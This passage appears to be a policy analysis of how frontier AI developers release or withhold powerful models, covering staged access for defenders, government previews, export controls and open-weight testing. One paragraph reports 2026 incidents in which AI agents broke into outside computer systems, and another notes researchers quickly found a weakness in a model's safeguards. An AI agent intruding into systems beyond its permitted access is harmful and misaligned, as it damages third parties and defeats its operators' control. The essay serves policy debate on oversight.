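Developers also run strong unreleased models, partly to help with their own AI research. The case for broad release gives little reason to publish these models or sell access to them. Nearly all the benefits its supporters describe come from having users, and a company can win users with a weaker model. If OpenAI released its best research tool, competitors could try to distill it, and it might help them build the next generation sooner. Defenders would gain from a stronger model, but OpenAI could offer it to a vetted group without releasing it publicly.

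Keeping a model inside the company means fewer people examine it, because outsiders see it only if the developer invites them. Anthropic had worked with the US government, AISI and private testers for thousands of hours to find weaknesses in Fable's safeguards, but Amazon's researchers found a new one within days of the launch. Once a model is public, academics can also check the developer's claims about it, competitors can compare it with their own, and customers complain when it fails.

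Trump's June order does not fill this gap. Developers may ask the government to assess a model they are still building, but the 30-day preview ends on the date they plan to share the model with trusted partners, so it does not cover a model they never intend to share. Pressure on public releases could worsen the problem, because a company that expects months of argument over a launch may decide to use the model privately and sell an older one.

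A model can also cause harm without being on sale. In the summer of 2026, companies disclosed several incidents in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, responded by calling for mandatory reporting of such incidents, powers to investigate the serious ones, and more insight into how companies use models internally. None of these measures would require a company to release the model.

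Export controls are a clumsy way to regulate what a developer does internally. The June directive interfered with Anthropic's internal work by barring foreign employees, and according to AI Frontiers, keeping it in place would have amounted to telling the company to stop developing models. But the directive gave officials no new information about how Anthropic used Fable or Mythos.

### Giving defenders a head start

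Staged release is meant to keep most of the benefits of wide access while giving defenders time to prepare. The government and selected companies use a model first to find and fix flaws in their own software, and the public gets access later. Frazier, writing in Lawfare, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had called for such a "kick the tires" period before Trump adopted a similar idea.

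The main evidence that it can work is Glasswing, whose members found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. R Street doubts that the head start lasts long. It reports that within weeks of the announcement, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same programs by running several older open-weight models together. But Anthropic had already shown that this code contained serious flaws, which made the search easier than starting from nothing. Finding a flaw is also only the first part of an attack, and Kimi K3's test results suggest that open-weight models were still much weaker at the rest. A head start of a few months seems realistic, at least in hacking.

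The choice of partners matters as much as the length of the delay. Large technology companies are easy to vet and have staff who can use a new model immediately. Trump's order also mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These have few such staff, and would probably gain more from a larger company using the model to check the software they share than from having access themselves. Foreign partners are the hardest to decide on. Leaving them out is simpler, but a flaw in a European bank's software can hurt American customers too, and allies who can't get the model will look for another.

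Allies may also wonder what the first users do with their early access. Chatham House notes that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. The NSA's director also decides which models the early-access programme covers. An intelligence service that discovers a flaw through early access can report it for repair or keep it for an attack, and a foreign government cannot tell which it chose. If the United States published rules requiring agencies to report most of the flaws they find this way, other countries would have more reason to accept a short wait.

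Delays before launch do much less harm than withdrawals after it. OpenAI's customers waited 13 days for GPT-5.6, which none of them relied on yet, and two weeks is a small part of a three-month lead. The removal of Fable cut off a service that people had already paid for, with no date for its return. Officials who want to limit a hosted model therefore have good reason to test it early and to say in advance when the testing will end.

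Open-weight models have to be tested before release because no one can intervene afterward. A developer could begin with hosted access for defenders, extend it to the public while watching for misuse, and publish the weights once comparable models are free to download or the worst flaws have been fixed. This approach would suit a model whose main danger is hacking, but a few months' delay would do much less to prepare people for a model whose main danger is biological.
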